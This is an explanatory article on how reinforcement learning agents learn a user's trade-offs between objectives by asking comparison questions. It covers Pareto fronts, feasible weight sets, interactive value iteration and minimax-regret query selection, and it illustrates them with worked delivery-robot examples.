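# Learning a user's trade-offs by asking: preference elicitation for reinforcement learning agents

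## Why an agent has to ask about trade-offs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from rewards, which are numbers it receives after each action. The standard version has one kind of reward, and the agent tries to collect as much of it as possible. Many real tasks have several goals. A self-driving car should be both quick and safe, and a hydroelectric dam should generate power without flooding the town below it. Doing better on one goal usually means doing worse on another, and people disagree about how much of one they would give up for the other. Preference elicitation is the practice of asking a particular person questions and inferring from the answers which trade-offs they would make.

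Engineers commonly guess the trade-offs instead of asking. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe this process for a dam. The engineer picks a large penalty for floods and some reward for power, trains the agent, looks at what it does, and edits the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineer sees only the behaviours produced by a handful of guesses, and that the choice belongs to someone else, such as the government responsible for the reservoir. They also cite a controller for a wet clutch, which should engage quickly but smoothly. One team combined both aims in a single reward and got acceptable results. A later team tried several ways of combining them and found controllers that performed better.

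### A reward with several parts

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a probability distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. In the multi-objective version, the reward after each step is a vector with one entry per objective, a quantity the user judges the agent on.

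A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. One run of a policy gives a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. Chance plays a part in most tasks, so the same policy can produce many different trajectories, and the natural summary of a policy π is its value vector, the expected total on each objective:

V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Each r here is a vector, so V(π) is one too.

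A delivery robot might have two objectives, speed and care. Speed is the number of parcels it delivers in a run, and care is a score out of ten for how gently it treats the parcels and the people it passes. If planning finds four policies with (speed, care) values of (10, 1) for A, (8, 6) for B, (5, 9) for C and (1, 10) for D, which is best?

That depends on the user's utility, a function that maps a value vector to a single number measuring how much the user likes it. The simplest kind is a weighted sum, w·V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …, in which the weights are non-negative and add up to one. (Gaussian-process models exist for users whose utility doesn't have this shape.) With two objectives, a single number w is enough, since speed gets weight w and care gets 1 − w. The utility of A is then 10w + (1 − w), or 1 + 9w, and the same calculation gives the other three.

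| Policy | Speed | Care | Utility | Best when w is | Utility at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 + 9w | above 5/7 (about 0.71) | 6.4 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 6 + 2w | between 0.5 and 5/7 | 7.2 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 9 − 4w | between 0.2 and 0.5 | 6.6 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 10 − 9w | below 0.2 | 4.6 |

The borders are the points where two utilities are equal. For B and C, 6 + 2w = 9 − 4w gives w = 0.5. Suppose this user's true weight on speed is 0.6. Then B is the right policy, but the robot does not know the weight, and the user may well not know it either.

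Hayes and colleagues point out that a weighted sum gives the same result whether one applies the weights to each trajectory before averaging or to the average itself. So the same w ranks single trajectories and whole policies, and the agent learns something about both from the user's answer to a question about either.

### What planning can settle without the user

No sensible user would want a fifth policy worth (4, 8), because C beats it on both speed and care. One policy Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front.

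Neither B nor C dominates a policy worth (6, 7), because it is gentler than B and faster than C. Its utility is 7 − w, which exceeds B's only when w is below 1/3 and C's only when w is above 2/3. No weight satisfies both conditions, so this policy is never the best choice for a user with a weighted sum, even though it is on the Pareto front. Running B on half the days and C on the other half would average (6.5, 7.5), which is better on both objectives. Hayes and colleagues note that if the user accepts policies that choose at random, mixtures of the policies that win for some weighted sum are enough for every user who likes more of each objective. Not every user will accept random choices. Patients, in their example, would probably object to a medicine chosen at random.

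A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best one for every user the model allows. For users whose utility is a weighted sum, A, B, C and D form a coverage set for the robot. Computing a coverage set is hard in a large problem, and much research on multi-objective reinforcement learning stops there. But each policy in the set is best for some user, and the robot can't learn which user it is working for by studying parcels or pavements. If it gave D to the user with w = 0.6, that user would get a utility of 4.6 instead of the 7.2 available. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, argue that researchers have neglected the step of choosing a policy for a particular user, and that doing it badly can lose much of what the planning gained.

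Showing the user the whole list would be fine with four policies, but choosing from it gets harder as the set grows, and a Pareto front can contain infinitely many policies. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining multi-objective agents, describes reading off the objective values as the typical way to choose. However, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) point out in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* that two policies can have practically the same value vector and behave quite differently, so a user who sees only the vectors cannot tell them apart. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, surveyed tools for exploring such sets, from visualisation to data mining, and found the work scattered across many fields. These tools make the options easier to see, but the user still has to weigh them.

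### Why not ask for the weights?

One problem with asking the user for w directly is that most people do not know their preferences as numerical weights. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, imagine a planner who could speed up a transport system with a new train line that would spoil a beautiful view. They say one could estimate the view's weight from the fall in nearby house prices, but that this forces people to express a preference in an unnatural form, and that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing between actual alternatives. Weighing such trade-offs is harder still when the user is a committee.

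A deeper problem is that a weight means nothing without the scale of its objective. Suppose each of the robot's parcels weighs two kilograms, and the company starts to record speed in kilograms delivered. A is now worth (20, 1) and B is worth (16, 6). A user who still says "0.6 on speed" gets 12.4 from A and 12.0 from B, so the software picks A, which is the wrong policy. To express the same preference in kilograms, the user would have to say 3/7, or about 0.43, and would then seem to put care ahead of speed, even though only the units have changed.

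This happens in practice too, since robot designers routinely balance quantities such as energy in kilowatt-hours and force in newtons. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, showed the effect in a toy problem with three actions and two objectives. With rewards on comparable scales, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 made the agent favour the second objective, as intended. When they multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20 without changing the weights, the agent switched to the action that was best for the first. They propose replacing the weights with limits on how much each objective can change the policy at each training step. These limits do not depend on the scale of the rewards, and they worked in the paper's tests, but somebody still has to choose them, and an ordinary user is no more likely to have limits in mind than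 weights.

An agent could put every objective on a common scale and then ask the user how to weight them, which is roughly what decision analysts do. Under the UK government's 2024 guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, analysts score the best option on each criterion 100 and the worst 0, so the weight has to reflect the gap between best and worst. In the guide's example of buying a family car, safety matters a great deal, but if all the cars on the shortlist are about equally safe, the rescaling stretches a trivial difference to 100 points, and safety should get a low weight to compensate. Analysts therefore ask people how much the swing from worst to best matters to them, rather than how important safety is.

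People tend to adjust their weights too little when the range of the options changes. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) found in two experiments that when people directly rated how important each attribute was, their weights did not respond to the range as they should have. Weights from questions about swings or trade-offs responded more, but still less than the theory requires. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) also found too little adjustment with both methods it tested. So a user who confidently gives a weight of 0.6 may be rating the attribute's importance in general, while the planner needs a weight that fits the range of the available options.

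### Asking for comparisons

A pairwise query, which shows the user two options and asks which one they prefer, avoids most of this. A user who values options by a weighted sum and answers without error picks V over V′ exactly when w·(V − V′) > 0. Suppose the robot's user is shown B, eight parcels with a care score of six, and C, five parcels with a care score of nine. The difference is (3, −3), so with weight w on parcels and 1 − w on care, the user prefers B when 3w − 3(1 − w) > 0, or w > 0.5. Our user, whose weight is 0.6, picks B without having to think about that number, and the software learns which side of 0.5 the weight is on. Describing the same two options in kilograms would not change the answer, so only the software has to keep track of the units.

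There is decent evidence that people find comparing easier than scoring. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, with 100 people in each. Some participants gave a number for every item, and the others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger value. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons so they could count errors the same way for both groups. When judging distances between cities, the people who compared were wrong 17% of the time and took a median of 84 seconds, while those who gave numbers were wrong 46% of the time and took 305 seconds. Comparing was faster and less error-prone in all seven tasks. This is slightly surprising, because anyone who has scored two items can read off which is larger, so scores ought to be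 at least as informative. The researchers explain the result by saying that people do not compare items by first scoring each one in their heads.

Most of those tasks had a correct answer, however, whereas a preference does not. The two closest to taste were rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of image search results. For these, "error" meant how often participants disagreed with each other, and comparing had a smaller advantage over scoring, with error rates of 29% against 31% for taglines and 22% against 27% for search results. Each comparison also gives less information, since a choice between two items provides at most one bit, while a score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values. An agent that relies on comparisons will therefore need a number of them, which is why much of the research is about which ones to ask.

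The scale of the rewards also affects the software. *MORAL* (2022), a method that learns weights from comparisons, keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights. If one objective's rewards are very large, a single answer can eliminate much of that distribution. The method therefore divides each reward by the average return of a policy trained on that reward.

### Before, during or after planning

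An agent can ask its questions at three different times, and the timing affects what the questions can be about.

Asking after planning means computing a coverage set first and then finding the user's favourite policy in it. Zintgraf and colleagues work this way, and they show users only options that the agent can achieve. They argue that showing unachievable options could bias the user, raise false hopes and waste questions. The agent can also stop asking once it knows which policy is best, even if it doesn't know the exact weights. The robot can choose B once it knows that w is between 0.5 and 5/7, without learning that w is 0.6. The drawback is having to compute the whole set, including policies that this user would never consider. The extra computation is easier to justify if the priorities will change. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a transport system whose weights depend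 on the daily price of pollution credits. One can compute the set once and then look up the right policy each morning.

An agent can instead ask before planning. It learns the user's weights by asking about hypothetical outcomes, then computes a single policy to suit them. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the allocation of donor hearts in the United States. The six objectives included years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the distance each heart travels. Participants compared two hypothetical outcomes side by side. In one pair, the first option offered 9.7 years of life per donor and gave transplants to 62.6% of patients from disadvantaged communities, while the second offered 10.4 years but gave transplants to 57.2% of those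 patients. The software rescaled every objective to run from 0 to 1 for its calculations but showed participants the ordinary units.

Twenty-six real people completed the study, whereas much of the evidence on elicitation comes from simulated users, programs that answer questions according to a hidden utility that the experimenters chose. The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained an allocation policy to match. In a simulation built on records from 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the utility that perfect foresight would have allowed, against 66% for the current US policy. The researchers measured utility with the elicited weights, so these figures show that the planning served the weights well but not that the weights were right.

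Zilberstein and colleagues defend the use of hypothetical outcomes because the patients, the supply of organs and clinical practice all change, while a utility over outcomes still applies to whatever policies become possible later. That seems a good reason for an institution like a transplant system, but a weaker one for a robot whose four policies will be the same next year. Hypothetical outcomes also have a drawback. Before planning, nobody knows at which weights the best policy changes, so the estimate of the weights has to be precise. Mone and colleagues warn that small changes in the weights can lead to drastically different policies. The robot is a mild example, since an estimate of 0.70 gives policy B, while 0.73 gives policy A, which is almost reckless.

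The remaining possibility is to ask during planning, so that the agent learns about its environment and its user together. Hayes and colleagues call this interactive decision support. Suppose the robot has so far found only A and C, and asks the user to choose between them. The user prefers C, by 6.6 to 6.4. The user would prefer C only if w is below 8/13, or about 0.62, so the robot can stop looking for policies that would be best only above that value and search elsewhere, including the region where it will find B. This can save a lot of computation. However, early questions can only compare policies the agent has already found, so the user may end up comparing options that the agent is about to improve on.

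### Known objectives or a whole reward

So far, the objectives have been given and only the weights have been unknown. Comparisons can also teach an agent a reward function from scratch, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train large language models. People compare pairs of trajectories (for a chatbot, pairs of replies), software fits a reward function that tends to score the preferred ones higher, and the agent then learns to maximise that reward.

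Learning an unknown reward is a much larger problem than learning how to weight known objectives. With known objectives, the delivery robot has to learn one number, the weight of speed against care. With an unknown reward, it has to learn how good every action is in every state from the same kind of one-bit answers, but it may also learn preferences that nobody thought to list. If the user hates the noise the robot makes, no weighting of speed and care can express that. People may notice that an objective is missing only when they see the results. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic system that treats pollution as one objective until somebody looks at a map and sees that the air around a school is bad. The designers then have to split pollution into two objectives, which the old weights don't cover.

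Some recent work lies between these two problems. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn a reward with several parts by asking a person which of two trajectories is better under a given set of weights. Having to apply the weights brings back some of the difficulty that comparisons were supposed to avoid. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, drop the weights and let the person answer that two trajectories are incomparable because one is better in some respects and worse in others. They treat this answer as information about where the objectives conflict. The agent has to know how many objectives there are, and it learns a reward for each. The result is a vector reward and a Pareto front, and someone still has to choose a policy from that front.

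## Narrowing the possible weights with each answer

When the objectives are known and the user's utility is a weighted sum, software can learn from answers by keeping track of which weights could have produced them. Preferring option x to option y means that

w·(x − y) ≥ 0

Both options are known, so x − y is a fixed list of numbers and only w is unknown. The equation w·(x − y) = 0 defines a flat boundary through the space of possible weights, and the user's choice determines which side to keep. The feasible set is the set of weights consistent with every answer so far.

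For the delivery robot, a cut is a point on the line from 0 to 1, and choosing B over C leaves the interval from 0.5 to 1. If the company added a third objective, such as battery use, the possible weights would fill a triangle, and each answer would cut it along a straight line. With any number of objectives, the remaining weights form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. There are no dents because if two sets of weights satisfy an inequality of this kind, so does any weighted average of them. The feasible set is easy to store because a list of inequalities, one per answer, describes it completely.

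All this assumes the user never answers wrongly. A wrong answer would rule out the true weights, and no later answer could bring them back.

### Ruling out policies without asking

An answer about one pair of policies often settles other pairs too. To find out which, the software solves linear programs. A linear program is the problem of making a linear expression as small or as large as possible while obeying a list of linear inequalities, and standard software solves even large ones quickly. To test whether x is at least as good as y for every feasible weight, the program is:

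- minimise w·(x − y)
- subject to w·(a − b) ≥ 0 for every earlier answer in which the user preferred a to b
- with non-negative weights that add up to one.

If the minimum is zero or more, x is at least as good as y under every feasible set of weights. If it is negative, the software swaps x and y and computes the minimum again. If both minimums are negative, some feasible weights favour x and others favour y, so only the user can say which is better.

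Suppose the robot's user has just chosen B over C, so w is at least 0.5. The utility of B minus that of D is 11w − 4, which is smallest at w = 0.5, where it equals 1.5, so the robot can rule out D without asking about it. The utility of A minus that of B is 7w − 5, which runs from −1.5 to 2 over the same interval, so either policy could still be better. When asked, the user prefers B, whose utility is 7.2 compared with 6.4 for A. This means that w is at most 5/7, and B is the only policy left.

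Testing pairs doesn't catch every hopeless policy. The policy worth (6, 7) is never the best choice, but no single rival beats it at every weight, so it would survive all the pairwise tests at the start. Benabbou and Perny (2015), in *Incremental Weight Elicitation for Multiobjective State Space Search*, test each option against all the others at once. They call an option possibly optimal if it is best for at least one member of the feasible set. In the robot's terms, where more is better, the program looks for the weight at which x does best relative to its strongest rival:

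- maximise t
- subject to w·(x − y) ≥ t for every other policy y, with w in the feasible set.

If the largest possible t is negative, then at every possible w, at least one other option has higher utility than x. For (6, 7), the largest possible t is −0.5, at w = 0.5, where its utility is 6.5 and B and C both have utility 7. Benabbou and Perny prove that solving one such program per option is enough to find all the possibly optimal options, and that the options can be tested in any order.

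Once the software eliminates a policy, it never has to reconsider it, because each answer can only shrink the feasible set of weights. A policy that is not best for any weight in a set cannot be best for any weight in a subset. The software can therefore ask questions during planning without later answers forcing the planner to start again.

### Finding the weight or finding the policy

Suppose a developer wanted to know the robot's weight itself, to within 0.01. They could find it reliably by bisection, asking a question whose cut falls in the middle of the interval, keeping the half that agrees with the answer, and repeating. After n answers the interval is 1/2ⁿ wide, so seven answers are enough, since 1/2⁷ is about 0.008. For a user with w = 0.6, the interval shrinks to (0.5, 1), then (0.5, 0.75), then (0.5, 0.625), and after four more answers to about (0.594, 0.602). But the third answer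 already puts w in the range where B is best, so the last four don't change what the robot does.

Choosing among the four policies directly takes two answers for any user. The software first asks the user to choose between B and C. If the user picks B, only A and B remain, so the software asks about those next. If the user picks C, then w is at most 0.5, which rules out A and B, so the software asks about C and D.

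Bisection also needs options the robot cannot deliver. The four policies form six pairs, with cuts at 0.2, 0.36, 0.5 (twice), 0.62 and 0.71. To place a cut at 0.75, the developer would have to invent a pair in which, for example, the user gains one parcel and gives up three points of care. Even comparing all six real pairs would only narrow w to between 0.5 and 0.62.

### From decision analysis to Markov decision processes

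This approach is much older than multi-objective reinforcement learning. Zionts and Wallenius (1976), in *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*, designed a method in which a computer asks a decision maker yes-or-no questions about whether they like particular trade-offs. They assumed that the person had a linear utility but couldn't write it down, and proved that the method converges. *Interactive multicriteria linear programming*, a later extension, explains that the method turns the answers into constraints on the weights. It also notes that if the person's real utility is curved, a weighted sum only approximates it, and the constraints can contradict each other.

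In *A Model of Multiattribute Decisionmaking and Trade-off Weight Determination Under Uncertainty*, White, Sage and Dozono (1984) described each weight by a set of possible values instead of a single number. People could give ranges or rankings, or state which alternatives they preferred, and the method had procedures for finding conflicts between their statements. Sage and White (1984) described the resulting software, ARIADNE, in *Development of a Mixed Scanning Interactive System for Decision Support*. Its "inverse aiding" feature ran the usual calculation backwards. The user ranked some alternatives as wholes, and a linear program worked out which ranges of weights fitted the ranking. A few ranked alternatives were enough to produce bounds, though Sage and White expected the computation to become cumbersome with many. Accepting ranges may also help people trust the result. *Preference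 Programming*, which deals with incomplete preference information, notes that people may distrust a result if they have to be more precise than they feel able to be.

Sage and White worked mostly on single decisions, where the software could go through a list of alternatives one by one. Their project also produced papers by White and El-Deib on decisions in several stages with imprecise utilities, which is closer to what a reinforcement learning agent faces. These problems can have too many policies to list and filter. For example, a Markov decision process with 90 states and 10 actions in each has 10⁹⁰ policies that always take the same action in the same state. The software therefore has to narrow the weights and build the policy at the same time.

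### Interactive Value Iteration

Weng (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, studied problems in which the agent knows the order of the possible rewards but not their sizes. This arises naturally when the rewards are qualitative. Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, in *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor*, give the example of a doctor who would readily describe a patient as "in a critical condition" or "doing well" but would be reluctant to put a number on either.

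It may not be obvious that this has anything to do with weighting objectives. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) explains the connection. Suppose that each of the robot's deliveries ends up damaged, late or on time, in increasing order of merit. A planner that doesn't know what these outcomes are worth can still calculate how many of each a policy will produce. The total reward is then

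(number damaged) × r₁ + (number late) × r₂ + (number on time) × r₃

This is a weighted sum, with the counts as the value vector and the unknown rewards as the weights. Preferring one collection of outcomes to another therefore cuts the space of possible rewards exactly as before. The rewards must be in the right order but don't have to add up to one.

Weng and Zanuttini (2013), in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, built this into value iteration, a standard planning algorithm. Ordinary value iteration sweeps through the states again and again. In each state it works out what every action is worth, using the latest estimates for the states that might come next, and keeps the best. The interactive version replaces these single numbers with bags of rewards, meaning counts of how many rewards of each level to expect, and sometimes asks a person,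 whom this literature calls the tutor, to compare two bags. It runs as follows:

1. The algorithm sets the worst reward to 0 and the best to 1. It can do this because shifting or stretching the whole scale does not change which policy is best. With k levels, k − 2 rewards remain unknown, and the feasible set starts as every way of giving them values in the right order.
2. Every state starts with an empty bag.
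3. In each state, the algorithm computes a bag for each action by adding the immediate reward to the expected, discounted contents of the bags for the next states.
4. It compares each new bag with the best one found so far in that state. If one bag has at least as many rewards at or above every level, it wins whatever the rewards are worth. If neither does, the algorithm runs the two linear programs described above.
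5. If the linear programs leave the matter open, the tutor chooses, and the algorithm adds the matching inequality to the feasible set.
6. The state keeps the winning bag, and the sweeps continue until the bags hardly change.

With three levels, the only unknown is u, the value of a late delivery, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the algorithm has to compare one damaged and one on-time delivery with two late ones. The first bag is worth 1 and the second is worth 2u. Which is worth more depends on u, so the tutor has to choose. If the tutor prefers the two late deliveries, u is at least 0.5. Later, perhaps in a different state, the algorithm might compare three damaged and two on-time deliveries with five late ones. These bags are worth 2 and 5u, and 5u is now known to be at least 2.5, so the algorithm chooses the late deliveries without asking the tutor.

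Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions needed to find an optimal policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. This bound is useful because the number of policies grows exponentially. But a polynomial can still be very large, so the bound does not guarantee that a tutor can answer all the questions before tiring.

Counting questions leaves out two kinds of effort. First, somebody has to give the algorithm the order of the reward levels before it starts, and sorting ten levels by pairwise comparisons takes at least 22 answers in the worst case. Second, the bags are hard for a person to compare. Their counts are expected and discounted, so a real question would rarely involve a whole number of late deliveries, such as two, and would more likely involve 1.37. Weng and colleagues note that the original algorithm assumes a tutor who makes no errors, and their own version,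 which learns by trial and error, allows for wrong answers. But comparing two lists of ten fractional counts is much harder than comparing two sets of parcels, and the experiments on these algorithms used simulated tutors, for which every pair of bags is equally easy to compare.

### Asking fewer questions

The original algorithm asks unnecessary questions because it queries the user as soon as it gets stuck. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) makes three changes to it.

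They began by delaying the questions until the algorithm had computed the bags for all the actions. With the robot's policies, suppose w is already known to be between 0.5 and 0.7, and the software considers A and C before B. The cut between A and C falls at 0.62, inside the interval, so the original procedure would ask the user to compare them. But B beats both throughout the interval, so the question is pointless, and considering all the policies first avoids it.

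With the questions waiting in a queue, the algorithm can also choose which to ask first. Gilbert and colleagues wanted questions that would remove a large part of the feasible set whatever the answer, and they tried three ways of scoring this:

- The Q-score counts how many of the other waiting questions an answer would settle, taking the less helpful of the two possible answers. This requires up to four linear programs for each of the other questions.
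- The K-score reuses the minimums from the dominance tests as a rough guide to how much of the feasible set lies on each side of the cut.
- The S-score draws random reward functions from the feasible set, 5,000 in the experiments, and counts how many fall on each side. The score is the smaller count, so the best question is the one that comes closest to an even split.

All three worked about equally well, with the S-score slightly ahead. For the robot, if every w between 0 and 1 counts equally, a question about C and D splits the possibilities 20 to 80, while questions about B and C or about A and D split them evenly, at w = 0.5. A user with w = 0.6 would pick A over D. That answer would eliminate both C and D, even though C was not in the question and A is not the right policy for this user.

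The last change was to tolerate small errors in the first few sweeps, where the bags are crude and will be replaced later, so comparing them precisely is often wasted effort. Gilbert and colleagues let the algorithm treat one bag as beaten by another if the other could be worse by only a small margin. The margin starts large and shrinks exponentially with each sweep, as e⁻ᵗ. The algorithm may not stop until the margin is below one ten-millionth, which takes 17 sweeps. Value iteration with their settings needs roughly a hundred sweeps anyway, so the tolerance probably adds little computing time.

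The researchers tested the changes on two problems modelled on real uses. In the first, which has 90 states and 10 actions, the agent divides three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changes. In the second, the agent guides a person with dementia through a task such as washing their hands. It can do anything from giving no prompt to calling a caregiver, and it has to give enough help without being intrusive. They generated the rewards and transition probabilities at random within the structure of each problem, and averaged the results over 20 runs with simulated tutors.

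| Version of the algorithm | Questions, server allocation | Questions, dementia assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| With delayed questions | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| With ordering added | 86.9 | 77.85 |
| With early errors allowed | 66.3 | 71.2 |

Delaying the questions accounts for the largest drop in both problems, even though it doesn't involve choosing better questions. Allowing early errors helped less consistently, saving about 20 questions in the server problem and fewer than 7 in the dementia problem. On randomly generated problems, though, delaying and tolerating errors together did better than delaying and ordering together. The final totals are much lower, but most people would still find 70 questions about bags of rewards tedious.

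### Why the number of reward levels matters most

Gilbert and colleagues tested the algorithm on random problems with ten reward levels. The original version asked about 80 questions with 100 states and 120 with 300 states. With all the improvements, it asked only about 40 with 300 states, and the total grew very slowly with the number of states. Adding reward levels had a much larger effect than adding states.

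This is because every state draws on the same list of rewards. If the tutor reveals in one state that a late delivery is worth more than half an on-time one, the algorithm can use this in every other state. More states mean more comparisons, but they all concern the same k − 2 unknown numbers. An extra reward level adds another unknown, and so another dimension to the feasible set, and answers about the existing levels may do little to narrow its range. In Weng and colleagues' trial-and-error version, the share of comparisons that went to the tutor likewise rose with the number of levels, but only slightly with the number of states.

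*Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions* (Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, 2016) provides a cleaner test because it keeps the number of states at 128 and changes only the number of unknown weights. Interactive Value Iteration asked simulated users about 17 questions with two weights, 41 with three and 69 with four. This is encouraging for a robot with two known objectives, which has only one number to learn whether it serves a single street or a whole city.

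### Planning more to ask less

Delaying questions until the end of a sweep helps, and delaying them longer can help more. Gilbert and colleagues waited for three sweeps at a time, which brought the total down to about 25 questions on random problems with 50 states, five actions and ten reward levels. But each state then has to keep several bags instead of one, and the number of bags can grow very quickly, so delaying every question until the end of planning may be impractical.

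Before asking any questions, Alizadeh and colleagues' method computes an approximate set of policies that could be best for some user. To choose pairs from that set, it samples 1,000 weight vectors and looks for the pair that splits them most evenly, much like the S-score. With three unknown weights and the finer of its two precision settings, it needed 16 questions where Interactive Value Iteration needed 42, and the two methods' final policies were about equally far from the best one. With four weights, the counts were 16 and 68. These are averages over 50 simulated users and only five random problems.

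Alizadeh and colleagues' method took much more computing time than Interactive Value Iteration. With three weights, it took about 52 minutes to prepare the policies and then nearly four minutes per user to choose the questions, while Interactive Value Iteration took seven seconds per user. Other users can reuse the prepared policies, but even with the preparation time spread over 50 users, the method took about 40 times as long per user.

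Benabbou and Perny's 2015 experiments show that asking during planning doesn't always require more questions than planning first. Their agent looks for a route through a network in which each step has several costs. It can discard a partial route once another route to the same place has a lower weighted cost for every feasible weight, since any continuation would add the same costs to both. They compared three procedures with simulated users, on networks with 200 places and five kinds of cost. All three chose questions by minimax regret. Finding every undominated route before asking took 23.5 questions and over three hours. Asking during the search, using estimated costs for unfinished routes, took 28.1 questions but only about two minutes. Asking during the search but only about finished routes took 13.1 questions but ten hours.

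So the timing of the questions may matter less than whether they are about finished options, which are at least real candidates. Benabbou and Perny (2017), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, found something similar with decision trees, where the unknown is how much the user values each outcome. Their method works backwards from the last decisions and asks questions as it goes. On trees with six decisions in a row, it took 19.7 answers and about a second, while finding all the possibly optimal policies before asking any questions took 9.4 answers and 12 minutes. On trees with nine decisions, which have 2⁵¹¹ policies, their method took 23 answers and about a minute, while finding the policies first had not finished after five hours.

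For problems of that size, asking during planning is the only practical option. For smaller problems, the extra computing seems well worth it when the answers come from people. In Alizadeh and colleagues' problems with three weights, an hour of preparation saved each user 26 questions.

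## Choosing questions by minimax regret

Suppose the user stops answering while several policies are still possible. The robot has to use one of them, and the user may lose utility by getting that policy instead of the best one for them. This loss is called regret. The robot can't compute it without knowing the weight, but it can compute the largest regret that any feasible weight would produce.

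The calculation has three steps:

- The pairwise max regret of x against a rival y is the most the user could lose by getting x instead of y: PMR(x, y) = max w·(y − x), over all feasible w.
- The max regret of x is its pairwise max regret against its most damaging rival: MR(x) = max PMR(x, y), over all policies y.
- The minimax regret is the smallest max regret that any policy has: MMR = min MR(x), over all policies x.

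The first step is a linear program, the dominance test with its sign reversed. It is even simpler for the delivery robot because each utility is a straight line in w, so the largest loss is always at one end of the feasible interval.

Before the robot asks any questions, w can be anything from 0 to 1. Using B instead of A loses 7w − 5, which is at most 2, when w = 1. Using B instead of C loses at most 3 (3 − 6w), and using B instead of D loses at most 4 (4 − 11w), both when w = 0. So B has a max regret of 4. The same calculation gives a max regret of 9 for A, 5 for C and 9 for D. B's is the smallest, so the minimax regret is 4, and a robot that had to start work now should use B.

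### The worst loss and the worst outcome

Maximin, an older and simpler rule for cautious choices, chooses the policy whose lowest possible utility is highest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), a paper on decisions with incomplete knowledge, points out that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two agree only in special cases. The robot's starting position is one of these cases. The lowest utilities are 1 for A, 6 for B, 5 for C and 1 for D, so maximin also favours B.

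For a different user, the rules can disagree. Suppose we know from a user's answers that w is at least 0.7. The utility of A is then between 7.3 and 10, and that of B is between 7.4 and 8. Maximin selects B, because 7.4 is more than 7.3. But B gives this user 2 points less than A if w is 1, while A is never more than 0.1 points worse than B. Minimax regret selects A, which seems much more sensible. Maximin depends only on the utilities at the weight where everything looks worst, even if all the good policies do about equally well there.

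Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier applied minimax regret to Markov decision processes with uncertain rewards. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), they say that maximin is easier to compute but leads to overly conservative policies, and that minimax regret works much better for choosing questions. One reason is that maximin gives no sign of when to stop asking. Knowing that B is worth at least 7 doesn't rule out another policy being worth 9, whereas a max regret of zero means that no other policy could be better.

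Under minimax regret, an option nobody chooses can affect the choice between the others. If the company withdrew policy A before the robot asked any questions, the max regret of C would fall from 5 to 3, because C's regret was largest when compared with A. The max regret of B would stay at 4, so the robot would switch from B to C. This is hard to justify, since the robot learns nothing from A's withdrawal about how the user values B and C. The effect can matter a lot if the user stops early, but it matters less if the robot keeps asking until the max regret reaches zero, because the final policy is then best for every feasible weight.

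### The current-solution query

The software can also use the regret calculation to choose a question. In what researchers call the current-solution strategy, it asks the user to compare the policy that has the smallest max regret with the rival policy that produces that regret. An answer in favor of the current policy rules out its worst case, while the opposite answer keeps the software from choosing a policy the user likes less.

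For the user with w = 0.6, the questions go as follows:

1. The current policy is B, and its most damaging rival is D. The user prefers B, by 7.2 to 4.6, so w is at least 4/11, or about 0.36.
2. The max regret of B is now 2, against A. The user prefers B, by 7.2 to 6.4, so w is at most 5/7.
3. The max regret of B is now about 0.82, against C. The user prefers B, by 7.2 to 6.6, so w is at least 0.5. The max regret of B is now zero.

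| Max regret of | Before any answer | After "B over D" | After "B over A" | After "B over C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3.27 | 3.27 | 1.5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.82 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 3.86 | 3.86 |
| Feasible w | 0 to 1 | 0.36 to 1 | 0.36 to 0.71 | 0.5 to 0.71 |

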